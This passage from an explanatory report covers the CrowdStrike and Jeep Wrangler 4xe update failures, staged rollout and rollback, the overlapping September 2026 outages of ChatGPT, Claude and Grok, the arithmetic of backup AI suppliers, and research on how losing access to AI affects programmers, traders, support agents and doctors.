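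Passengers have had less success suing CrowdStrike. A federal court in Texas dismissed their class action in June 2025 because a federal law on airline deregulation bars state-law claims related to airline services. CrowdStrike (2025) quotes the court's view that the law applied even though the passengers sued the software company instead of the airline. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. Passengers could still seek refunds from Delta, and a federal judge in Atlanta allowed a proposed class action over those refunds to go ahead.

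CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note from its annual report, shows that the incident cost the company $60 million in the financial year of the outage and $118 million in the next, after insurance. It spent another $18 million in the three months to April 2026, bringing the total to $196 million, including legal and professional fees. The company describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and says that insurance covers them entirely. A few large customers may have recovered more. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that an insurer is refusing a claim from United Airlines because it says third parties have already compensated the airline in full, but that is only the insurer's side of the dispute.

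### The Jeep that lost power

On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep began sending an over-the-air update to its Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid. The update was for the telematics module, which connects the car to the mobile network, and Jeep meant it to improve connectivity. Owners had to tap a pop-up message on the screen to accept it.

Some owners who installed the update lost drive power while moving. Mopar Insiders' *Jeep® Wrangler 4xe Over-The-Air (OTA) Update Leaves Owners Stranded* reports that this sometimes happened at highway speed. According to a recall report quoted by The Drive, after the update the telematics module could fail to communicate properly with the hybrid control processor, which manages the drive system. The processor might then reset itself, and if the car was moving, it could lose power without warning. Owners who agreed to the update for better connectivity had no reason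 to think it could stop the car.

Many owners found out about the faulty Jeep update when their cars showed warning lights, had trouble selecting a gear or suddenly lost power. Others learned from posts and videos by fellow owners, and a company statement appeared on an owners' forum. Some dealers had not heard of the update when customers contacted them. Particle.news' *Jeep Pulls Faulty OTA Update After Wrangler 4xe Power-Loss Reports* says that Jeep halted the rollout and told owners who had not yet installed the update to postpone it when the pop-up appeared. It told those who had already installed it to avoid the hybrid and electric modes.

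On Saturday evening Jeep sent a second update that restored the previous software. *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* reports that it installed itself with no pop-up. The car had to be switched on for at least ten minutes somewhere with good mobile coverage, which would not have helped an owner stuck on a remote trail. But the faulty update had left the mobile connection working, so Jeep could send the repair the same way, and nobody had to visit 24,000 cars. CrowdStrike also withdrew its file quickly, but most of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive the new one.

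Jeep's parent company, Stellantis, reported a formal recall on 17 October. It covered 24,238 vehicles, all of which the company believed had the defect (Dealership Guy, 2025). That figure does not show how many lost power. Jeep had rolled back the software and changed a setting on its servers, but it was still working on a permanent remedy when it wrote to owners on 20 November, according to Car Complaint Data.

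Drivers lost the use of their cars for part of a weekend or longer, and some needed a tow. A delivery driver could have lost two days' pay. None of the reports estimates these losses. The danger on the road was probably worse than the expense.

### Sending an update to a few machines first

Staged rollout means sending an update to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, most of them within minutes. If the company had noticed and stopped there, the other 8.4 million would have kept working. With a first group of 0.1%, only about 8,500 would have failed. For the recalled Jeeps, a first group of 1% would have been about 242 cars.

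Sending an update to a small group first works only if the vendor waits long enough for the fault to show. A security sensor runs whenever the computer is on, so an hour would have been plenty for CrowdStrike, but a car's fault may appear only when someone drives it. If one in fifty of the updated Jeeps lost power on the first day, a group of 242 would produce about five failures. The vendor would need to hear of them and recognise the pattern before sending the update to everyone else. Those drivers would still have been in danger, so a maker should try an update on its own cars first.

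Rare faults are harder to catch. Suppose an update crashes one computer in 10,000, and one in 1,000 crashes on any given day for other reasons. In a first group of 85,000, the vendor expects 85 ordinary crashes, give or take about nine, and the update adds eight or nine more, too few to stand out. The full release would crash about 850 computers, far fewer than on 19 July. A fault that affects every machine after a delay is more dangerous. If it appears only on the first day of the next month, a one-day trial will miss it.

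If an AI product's model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can restore the old model without touching anyone's device. A robot that runs its model on board is closer to the CrowdStrike case, because a bad update could leave it unable to download a fix. A changed model may also give worse answers without crashing, as some chatbot users have complained, and crash reports from the first 1% of users would not reveal that.

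### Should users be able to refuse?

Security companies have a strong argument against letting users refuse updates. Attackers study each new fix to find the flaw it repairs, then look for machines that still have the flaw. CrowdStrike says in its summary of the incident that regular updates let security products adapt quickly to new threats. Refusing an update can also harm other people, because attackers use one infected machine to reach the next. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware spread worldwide through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. It hit computers whose owners had not installed the fix, and English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments.

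Delay has a cost too, even when it is part of a staged rollout. Let b be the chance that an update crashes every machine it reaches, and a the chance that attackers break into a waiting machine because it doesn't have the update yet. If a crash costs C and a break-in costs A, waiting is worthwhile for those machines when

a × A < b × C

Suppose one update in 10,000 is as bad as CrowdStrike's. If a break-in does no more harm than a crash, waiting makes sense as long as attackers would break into fewer than one in 10,000 of the waiting machines. But a break-in can lead to stolen data or a ransom demand. If it does fifty times as much harm as a crash, the limit falls to one in 500,000. A day's wait could then be too long during a fast-moving attack, but an hour's wait might still be acceptable because it exposes machines for a twenty-fourth of the time. An hour's wait would clearly have been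 justified for CrowdStrike's update of 19 July, because the update was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, and the harm from delaying it would have been tiny.

So vendors can accept the security argument and still give users some control. A company might have to install every security fix but be free to put it on its spare computers on Monday and its check-in desks on Tuesday. Most households have no spare machines and no one to test updates, so they depend on the vendor to stage the rollout. The Jeep pop-up was a poor substitute because it let owners refuse the update but gave them no useful basis for deciding. The people who installed updates promptly, as careful owners usually should, were the ones who got the fault.

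Rollback, which means returning to the previous version, deals with faults that testing misses. In the most robust kind, the device keeps the last version that worked and returns to it automatically, without the vendor's help, if it fails to start two or three times in a row. A sensor built this way could have dropped the bad file by itself, and most of those 8.5 million machines would have been working again within minutes. Attackers may try to force a device back to a version with a known flaw. The vendor can limit this risk by blocking versions it knows to be dangerous, and an automatic rollback after a crash would normally go back only one version.

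### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It now tests every field with something other than a wildcard, and runs every new content pattern through its test procedures before release. Content files go first to a small test group, then to successively larger ones, with a pause at each stage and a rollback if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where to install the files. The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. The staged release and the customer controls matter most, because they limit the damage from unforeseen errors.

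Since 2025, Microsoft has required security companies that work closely with Windows to release updates gradually and monitor the results. It has also been building ways for security products to do more of their work outside the kernel, where a fault is less likely to bring down the whole computer. CrowdStrike had promised to cooperate on this, but wrote in August 2024 that much work remained before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver. The drawback of running outside the kernel is that malware inside it may be able to hide from the security program or switch it off.

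Microsoft also developed a way to repair computers that repeatedly fail to start, called Quick Machine Recovery, which it announced in November 2024 and released in 2025. The computer opens a small recovery system, connects to the network and downloads a fix, so a technician may not need to visit it. This works only if the computer can connect to a network before Windows starts and Microsoft has a fix ready to send.

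## The day ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed together, September 2026

On Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, three of the most widely used AI chatbots, failed within an hour and a half of one another. All three were working again by early afternoon on the US East Coast, and nobody had to repair a computer by hand, as people did after the CrowdStrike update. But many people rely on a second chatbot when their first fails, and that morning the second was quite likely to be down too.

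### Four hours on a Thursday

Anthropic's Claude had the first confirmed trouble, at about 9:23 a.m. US Eastern time. Problems began seven minutes later at Grok, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex began to fail more than an hour after that. The times below come mostly from the companies' status records and statements, as reported in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). The times for Google's Gemini come from user reports in Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), a Slovenian magazine article.

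| Service | Began | Ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9:23 a.m. | 12:16 p.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 9:30 a.m. | about 1:05 p.m. | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 10:43 a.m. | 12:55 p.m. | A "routing error" |
| Gemini | about 10:45 a.m. | about 11:15 a.m. | None; Google confirmed no outage |

OpenAI fixed its routing error at about 11:17 a.m., but its status page shows another period of errors after that. The incident periods in all three companies' official records overlap for 78 minutes, from 10:58 a.m., when OpenAI opened its incident, to 12:16 p.m.

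SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and to "our impacted compute partners", the companies that rent its computing capacity. Musk promised "corrective action". Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that SpaceXAI neither named those partners nor disclosed what went wrong in Memphis.

Some tools kept working during the outage, and a Claude user who knew to switch models could probably have worked for much of it. Anthropic's list of affected models, copied in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), covers its most capable ones: Mythos and Fable 5.1, Mythos and Fable 5, and three versions of Opus. It doesn't include Claude Sonnet 5, which had a separate 19-minute fault earlier in the morning. By 11:25 only two versions of Opus still had trouble.

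OpenAI's incident affected 15 components of ChatGPT and four of Codex, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. None of these were part of OpenAI's API, which other companies' programs use to access its models, so many of those programs may have kept working. Gemini also seems to have stayed up for most people. Downdetector received about 500 reports of problems with it, compared with a peak of more than 35,000 for ChatGPT in the United States.

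The failures came during the working morning on the US East Coast and the afternoon in Europe. The IT department at Duke University in North Carolina posted a service notice, *AI* (2026), covering ChatGPT, Codex and any other application that relied on OpenAI's models. The department confirmed the recovery at 2:33 p.m., more than an hour and a half after OpenAI did.

### Which rivals share machines

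Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX, whose chatbot competes with its own. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reports that the deal, which Anthropic announced in May, provides 300 megawatts of capacity from Colossus 1, a supercomputer near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic planned to use it for requests from Pro and Max subscribers. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Anthropic took all the capacity at Colossus 1 and also relies on infrastructure from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

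Google supplies Anthropic, and both companies rent from SpaceX. *SpaceX reportedly rented out Colossus 1 AI data center* (TechYes, 2026), summarising Bloomberg's reporting, puts Google's rent at $920 million a month and Anthropic's at $15 billion a year. None of the reports of the outage names OpenAI as a tenant in Memphis.

SpaceX apparently had capacity to rent out because Colossus 1 didn't suit its own plans. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* reports that SpaceX had not built the site uniformly enough to use it as part of a larger cluster for training models. Musk has described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, and has said SpaceX "might need it back at some point". Claude subscribers therefore depend to some extent on a competitor's willingness to renew the lease, as well as its ability to keep the site powered.

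### A shared fault, a rush of users, or chance

SpaceXAI has confirmed that the Memphis outage stopped Grok and affected some of its tenants. Anthropic has confirmed an infrastructure fault, and OpenAI has confirmed a routing error. No company has said that its failure shared a cause with another's, so any link is inferred. The evidence for a link between the Claude and Grok failures is much stronger than the evidence linking either to ChatGPT's.

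Claude and Grok failed seven minutes apart, and Anthropic had a large block of computers in the city where SpaceXAI's centre went down. Chance is a poor explanation for that timing. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) lists 24 official Anthropic incidents in a single month. At that rate, the chance of one starting within seven minutes before or after a given Grok failure is less than 1%. Claude's users also received errors meaning "overloaded", as would be expected if Anthropic had lost many machines and the rest could not handle all the requests, although other faults produce the same error.

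A shared fault in Memphis is probably the reason Claude and Grok failed together. If Anthropic rents the whole of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other SpaceX machines, so the fault must have reached both sets. This is plausible because SpaceXAI's apology covers both Grok and the tenants. Claude's errors appear in the records a few minutes before Grok's, but people enter these times, often after the event, so the gap means little. Anthropic could settle the matter by naming the supplier, but it has not done so. Six days earlier it blamed a different fault on "an upstream cloud provider", which it also did not name.

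No shared fault has been found that explains ChatGPT's outage. Some coverage blamed a Microsoft data-centre region in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's incident history. Amazon and Google reported no cloud failure either, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally. The AI companies might still share a component that no public status page covers.

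ITPro reported another theory from users of the social network X, that people who could not use Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits, and OpenAI has had an outage of this kind before. According to OpenAI, unusually heavy traffic on 8 November of an earlier year pushed the machines that route requests past their memory limits. As more of them failed, the rest could not handle the load, and the service recovered only after engineers restricted traffic and let it back in slowly. An overload like that could reasonably be called a routing error.

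But so could a configuration mistake like the one behind OpenAI's outage on 25 July 2026, when an update changed its routing in a way that an internal service could not handle. The relative sizes of the services also count against the overload theory. At their peaks, Claude drew about 1,400 complaints on Downdetector and Grok about 1,200, together around 7% of ChatGPT's. If complaints roughly track user numbers, ChatGPT could have taken in everyone from both services with a fairly small rise in traffic. Overload is more plausible for Codex, which has far fewer users than ChatGPT and is an obvious substitute for programmers who had lost Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

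The Gemini reports are a stronger hint that users moved between services. They began and ended at almost the same times as OpenAI's routing error, and they started more than an hour after the Memphis outage. Google rents from SpaceX, but if the Memphis fault had affected Gemini, the reports would presumably have started at 9:30. It seems more likely that some ChatGPT users tried Gemini and found it slow, or reported the wrong service.

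Coincidence, perhaps with some extra load from Claude users switching over, is a reasonable explanation for ChatGPT's failure because small faults are so common. OpenAI's public list has 36 incidents for July 2026 and 19 for August. At those rates, there is a 7% to 13% chance that at least one would begin during Claude's outage of nearly three hours. Claude's 24 incidents in January lasted nearly four hours each on average, so the two companies' records should overlap several times a month without any common cause. Most of these incidents are much smaller than the one on 3 September, so an overlap that large is rarer than these figures imply. But faults probably cluster in working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers are making changes, which makes overlaps more likely.

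### How often AI services fail

Over the 90 days to early September, OpenAI reported 99.64% availability for ChatGPT, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for claude.ai. Notebookcheck converts these figures to about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. OpenAI's API had much less downtime, about 78 minutes, with 99.94% availability.

These figures probably overstate the services' reliability. OpenAI reported 100% availability for Codex over the same 90 days, although it also reported that some users had errors in Codex on three of those days (23 July, 25 July and 3 September). A fault that stops some requests for some users may barely change an average across all users, even when an affected user loses the whole morning.

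Ookla's 471-day study relied on complaints instead, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 high-disruption days it recorded in the first quarter of 2026. Growth in use probably explains part of that. Complaints are also a rough measure of disruption. On 3 September, ChatGPT drew 25 times as many complaints as Claude, although Claude was down for longer. People also complain about services that are working, as some may have done with Gemini.

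Anthropic's own records partly support Ookla's figure for Claude. Anthropic recorded 24 incidents in January 2026 and classed five of them as major. At that rate, a quarter would have about 72 incidents, 15 of them major, and Ookla's count of 39 days falls between those numbers. So Claude did fail often in early 2026, and the high count is not just a product of Ookla's method. The January record can't show whether Claude failed less often a year earlier.

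The same report lists about 89 hours of incident time for Anthropic that month and about 45 for OpenAI. These totals are far higher than the availability figures imply because they count every hour in which any model or feature had trouble. Gemini and Grok had no official incidents in January, which may reflect good engineering or a higher threshold for announcing a problem. IsDown warns against comparing companies directly.

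### Where the faults begin

In the Microsoft study by Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, most incidents began in the software that runs the model, and nearly all affected only one endpoint. According to OpenAI, most of its larger failures began instead in a network, a login system or a configuration change, parts that nearly every request passes through.

On 23 July 2026, ChatGPT, Codex and the API had errors on and off for nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced the problem to routine network maintenance by an infrastructure provider. The provider's maintenance software extended the work to devices it should have left alone, including some that carried traffic in and out of whole regions, and removed the routes that traffic used. Requests between OpenAI's own services then failed or timed out. OpenAI moved traffic away from the affected region, and the provider reversed the change. But the provider's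 automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, which are floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a system, then began dropping traffic in further regions. The service could not recover until engineers had those defences lifted. Amazon had a similar problem in October 2025, when its automatic health checks removed healthy servers.

The configuration fault of 25 July followed two days later. It was OpenAI's fourth incident in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). In another incident, a brief fault elsewhere overloaded a login component, and people could not sign in to ChatGPT, Codex or the developer site. OpenAI found that the component had too little spare capacity.

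On 18 November 2025 an outside network company sent out a faulty configuration that blocked ChatGPT's website for about three hours. OpenAI (2025) confirmed that the phone apps and the API did not use that route and kept working, so people locked out of the website could have switched to the app.

OpenAI is more likely to write up a big failure than a small one, so these cases can't show how common each cause is. But they show that the failures most people notice often have nothing to do with the model. Switching to another model from the same vendor helps if one model is overloaded, as with Claude on 3 September, but not if the login system is down.

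### The arithmetic of a second supplier

Suppose two AI services are each down for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours, which is close to the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. If their failures are independent, both would be down at the same time for an average of 0.5% of those 44 hours, or about 13 minutes a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each service's downtime has a cause that stops both. The shared part is a tenth of 44 hours, or 4.4 hours. The other nine-tenths still overlap by chance, which adds about 11 minutes. The user is without either service for about four and a half hours a year, roughly twenty times as long as independence would give. If d is the share of time each service is down and s is the part of that downtime with a shared cause, both are down for a fraction of the year close to

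s × d + [(1 − s) × d]²

With numbers like these, the first term makes up almost all of the total. Adding a third supplier exposed to the same cause would save only the 11 minutes. Replacing the second supplier with one that shares a twentieth of the downtime instead of a tenth would save more than two hours.

An imperfect backup still cuts the time without any service from 44 hours to four and a half, or by about 90%. A second supplier is useful even though three chatbots failed together, because more often one fails while the others keep working.

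Whether the backup is worth paying for depends on how much an hour of downtime costs. The bookkeeper in the earlier example loses $5 for each hour without an AI service. In a working year of 2,000 hours, downtime of 0.5% amounts to 10 hours and costs the bookkeeper $50. A second subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, so buying one only to cover outages would waste money. A free account with another vendor would do nearly as well. A firm that loses $100 an hour and has no other fallback would lose $1,000 over the same 10 hours, far more than the price of the subscription.

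### What to check before relying on a backup

Customers struggle to find out how much downtime two services share. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear account of the cause, businesses "cannot accurately assess systemic risk". Knowing the names of a vendor's suppliers helps a little. Claude and Gemini, for example, have at least two suppliers in common, Google and SpaceX. But Anthropic spreads its work over several providers, and a customer can't tell which one will handle a particular request.

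The vendors' public incident histories are more useful. A customer can compare the last 90 days of two status pages and add up the minutes when both showed serious problems. If the total is far higher than chance would produce, the two services are poor backups for each other, whatever the reason. Ninety days is a short record for rare events, and the vendors write these pages themselves. On 3 September, complaints on Downdetector rose before the official notices appeared, so it makes sense to check Downdetector as well.

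Many writing assistants and customer-service tools run on another company's model, and Duke's notice covered products of this kind. A company that uses ChatGPT and keeps one of these tools as a backup may find that both send their requests to OpenAI. The vendor should be able to say which model its product uses and whether it switches to another when the first fails. Some businesses install software that switches models automatically. This saves time, but every request then depends on that software, whichever model it goes to.

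A backup also has to be ready before the outage. The user needs a working account and copies of any files and standing instructions stored outside the main service. Trying the backup on an ordinary day's work will show whether its answers are good enough. It may still be slow during an outage, because many other people will be switching to it at the same time.

### Models on one's own machine

A language model that runs on the user's own computer avoids nearly all of these shared causes. Once downloaded, it needs no login, no data centre in Memphis and no internet connection. Notebookcheck mentions Meta's Muse Glimmer, which is free and needs a computer with at least 24 GB of graphics memory, and another model that fits on an iPhone. The site acknowledges that such models don't match the large cloud ones, but considers them more useful in an outage than a second paid subscription.

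That is right for some kinds of work. A small model can probably tidy up a letter, summarise a document or explain an error message well enough for someone to keep working through the morning. It is a much weaker substitute on the long programming jobs that people give to Codex or Claude Code, where success depends largely on the quality of the model. It also can't reach conversations or files that the user has stored only with the cloud service.

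The cost depends mainly on what the user already owns. Someone whose computer has enough memory can install a model for free, though they may never need it. For the bookkeeper, buying a powerful graphics card to cover four and a half hours of downtime a year would make little sense. It might make sense for a clinic or small factory that cannot stop work, or for anyone with an unreliable internet connection, because losing broadband cuts off a second cloud service as well as the first.

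## What happens to work when AI is taken away

Status pages record how long a chatbot was down, but not how much work its users failed to do. That lost work depends on the last term in the loss formula, the share of the service's value that no fallback replaces. Researchers have tried to measure it by studying people during outages, during a four-week ban on ChatGPT in Italy, and in trials that paid volunteers to stop using AI. The results ranged from a small rise in output to a fall of a third.

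### Delayed work and lost work

The most detailed evidence on AI outages concerns programmers who trade on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger shared by thousands of computers). Their programs look for small profits, for example by buying a digital coin on one exchange and selling it for slightly more on another. Ethereum records every new program and every trade that older programs make, so researchers can check whether an AI outage stops people from writing trading software, stops existing software from trading, or both.

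Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, matched these records with a registry of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026. The registry includes 709 disruptions that affected developers and lasted one to 24 hours, at 17 companies that make AI models. In about one hour out of every seven, at least one of the 17 had a disruption. The main estimate uses only the outages at OpenAI and Anthropic. Wu counted how many of 8,997 blockchain accounts released a new trading program each day.

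A plain comparison of outage days with other days could mislead, because outages and software releases may both be more common on weekdays. Wu therefore compared days within the same month and allowed for the day of the week. The model assumes that each hour of outage changes the number of releases by a fixed percentage, with separate percentages for the day itself and for each of the next three days. A fall to 0.67 of the usual rate in an eight-hour outage works out at about 5% an hour, since 0.95⁸ is roughly 0.66. The estimates for an eight-hour outage were:

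| Day | Accounts releasing a new program (usual rate = 1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

A change whose interval includes 1 could easily be due to chance, and the rebound on the third day is one of these. Wu attributes the uneven pattern to the time it takes to write, test and release a program. An AI outage during final testing delays that day's release, while one that comes when the programmer is still writing delays a release planned for two days later.

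Work missed during an outage is only delayed if people catch up afterwards; otherwise it is lost. Suppose ten traders normally release one program each per day. Based on the table, they would release 6.7 + 8.2 + 6.6 + 12.3, or about 34 programs over the four days instead of 40. They fall 8.5 short over the first three days and make up 2.3 of that, about a quarter, on the fourth. The rest may have come after the four days or not at all. Wu puts the four-day total at 15% below normal, with an interval from 0.1% to 30.6%, so the traders may have caught up almost completely or ended the period nearly a third short.

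Programs that were already running kept trading, making 99% of their usual number of trades between exchanges across the outage hours of all 17 vendors. A language model needs several seconds to answer, and these programs decide in thousandths of a second, so they can't consult one while trading. More ordinary software also keeps working during an outage if it doesn't consult a model while it runs. A spreadsheet formula that ChatGPT wrote last month still works, but a customer-service bot that sends every question to ChatGPT doesn't.

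Liquidations did fall during outages, to between a fifth and a half of their usual rate, and Wu could not explain why. In a liquidation, other traders repay part of a loan whose collateral has lost too much value, and take the collateral at a discount. Liquidations come in bursts when prices drop, so the outages may have happened when markets were calm. In one comparison, liquidations were already low before the outages began. But another comparison, with the day before each outage, leaves open the possibility of a real drop on the day of the outage.

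The blockchain doesn't record who uses AI, so the link between the outages and the missing programs is inferred. The inference is fairly good, because the same traders released their non-trading programs at close to the normal rate, and a general internet fault would presumably have delayed both kinds. The effect was smaller on Base, a second blockchain, where the number of traders releasing programs fell to 88% of the usual rate two days after an outage. A count of releases also gives a trivial revision the same weight as a new trading strategy, and one person may own several accounts.

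Share trading dips during outages too. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) studied eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during them, according to *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee). The drop was larger for companies that had just released news, when investors have the most to read. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) divided the trading day into five-minute intervals and found 5.6% less volume and 6.3% fewer trades by private investors during outages. The result held when the analysis left out days with company news or major economic announcements.

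WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that soon after ChatGPT appeared, private investors' trades began to follow a measure of sentiment that the researchers had extracted with AI. The trades stopped following it during ChatGPT outages.

According to all three studies, many investors use ChatGPT, but a drop in trading during an outage does not necessarily mean that investors lose money. An investor who delays a purchase may get a better or worse price, and one who misses a bad trade because of the outage is better off. Cheng told Lee that fears of one AI tool's failure shutting down the market were unwarranted, because large institutions also have competing tools. That is reasonable for an outage like those of 2023, but less so when three chatbots fail on the same morning.

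### Skills that stay and skills that fade

An outage should disrupt work less if using AI has taught people to do the work better themselves. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) tested this with more than 5,000 customer-support agents, many of whom got an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats with customers. Compared with before they had the assistant, these agents' chats took 10% to 15% less time when it was working and 15% to 25% less time during large outages.

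The assistant's failure was probably not what made the agents faster. Large outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have asked easier questions at those times. The change over time is more informative. During outages, agents who had used the assistant for only a month were hardly any faster than before they had it, but those with three months' experience were faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Those who usually ignored them were no faster than before, even after months with the assistant.

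The agents had plenty of practice working alone, because even on a normal day the assistant offered no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, and agents followed only 38% of those it made. The outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, so they can't show how long the agents' skill would last without the assistant. The outage analysis measured only chat length, and a short chat may leave the customer's problem unsolved. A later randomised trial at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), found that customer ratings rose for the weakest agents and fell for the strongest, but left long-run learning and loss of skill to future research.

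Doctors at four Polish centres may have become worse at finding adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, without AI after their centres introduced it. The software marks suspicious spots on the screen during a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

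If lost skill is the cause, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found. The patients harmed would have no way of noticing. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The centres did 734 further colonoscopies with AI in the later period, so the total rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have missed more. In those 734, the detection rate was 25.3%, which is also below the earlier rate without AI. Either the doctors' skill had declined by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The study covered 19 very experienced doctors, so it can't show what happens to trainees who learn with AI from the start.

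The support agents and the doctors used AI differently, which may explain the opposite results. An agent who tried a suggested sentence saw how the customer reacted and could use it again the next day. Doctors whose software marks adenomas on the screen get little practice in finding them. They may also search less carefully because they expect the mark, and that habit could persist when the software is off.

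All ten heavy chatbot users in the South Korean diary study told Oh and colleagues that relying on language models had held back their skills. One, a junior programmer, described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". These are self-assessments rather than test results. The participants also said they understood work more clearly when they had done it alone, because they had to follow the reasoning themselves.

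### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. Two groups of economists used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. Both compared the change in Italy with the change in similar countries over the same weeks. If output fell by 4% in Italy and rose by 2% in France, they would attribute a fall of about 6% to the ban.

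Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban with the first four after it began. Among more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, they found no significant change in overall output. Italians with newer accounts became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from a base of around 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had given beginners faulty code that took them a long time to correct. But across all users, the chance of closing an issue, such as a bug report, fell by roughly a third from a very low base.

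Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban and then returned to its earlier level. The newest quarter of users produced 15.2% less, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though the evidence for that is weaker. The evidence of lasting harm is thin. Bonabi and colleagues say that novices had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban, but also report that their output by then was not significantly different from its level before.

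One study found that beginners did better without ChatGPT, and the other found that they did much worse. The longer period can't be the whole explanation, because Bonabi and colleagues found a fall of 7.9% across all users in the first week alone, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. Kreitmeir and Raschky also mainly recorded whether a user was active on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues added up contributions, and someone can be active on more days yet contribute less in total. But Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they counted contributions. They also classed the newer half of accounts as less experienced, a much broader group than the newest quarter. None of these differences clearly explains the conflicting results.

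Some Italians got round the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped within days. Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, remained available. To check whether people had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared programming languages that Copilot supported with those it didn't. They found that the ban had similar effects on both, which suggests that few had switched. Anyone who kept using ChatGPT through a VPN would have made the measured loss smaller than the true one.

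The ban also affected financial analysis. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues report that Italian analysts used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts. Both groups covered the same companies, so a lack of company news can't explain the gap.

ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, and few people had reorganised their work around it. Programmers now hand whole tasks to agents such as Codex and Claude Code, so they would probably lose far more than 6.4% in a four-week ban.

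### People who don't want to work without AI

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure how losing AI affects programmers' work by asking them to do some tasks with AI and some without, but many no longer wanted to take part. In its earlier trial, in the first half of 2025, experienced programmers had taken 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025 it began a new trial that eventually covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The programmers chose the tasks in advance, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

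METR ran a trial in which programmers had to do half their work without AI, and more of them declined to join for that reason than in an earlier trial. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for programmers from the earlier trial (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR considers these numbers unreliable and thinks the true gains are probably larger, because the missing people and tasks are the ones that AI helps most.

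The refusals are further evidence that studies of volunteers underestimate the loss, but they don't prove that these programmers couldn't work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave programmers less reason to put up with the inconvenience. And a programmer who turns down the trial can carry on using AI, which isn't possible in an outage.

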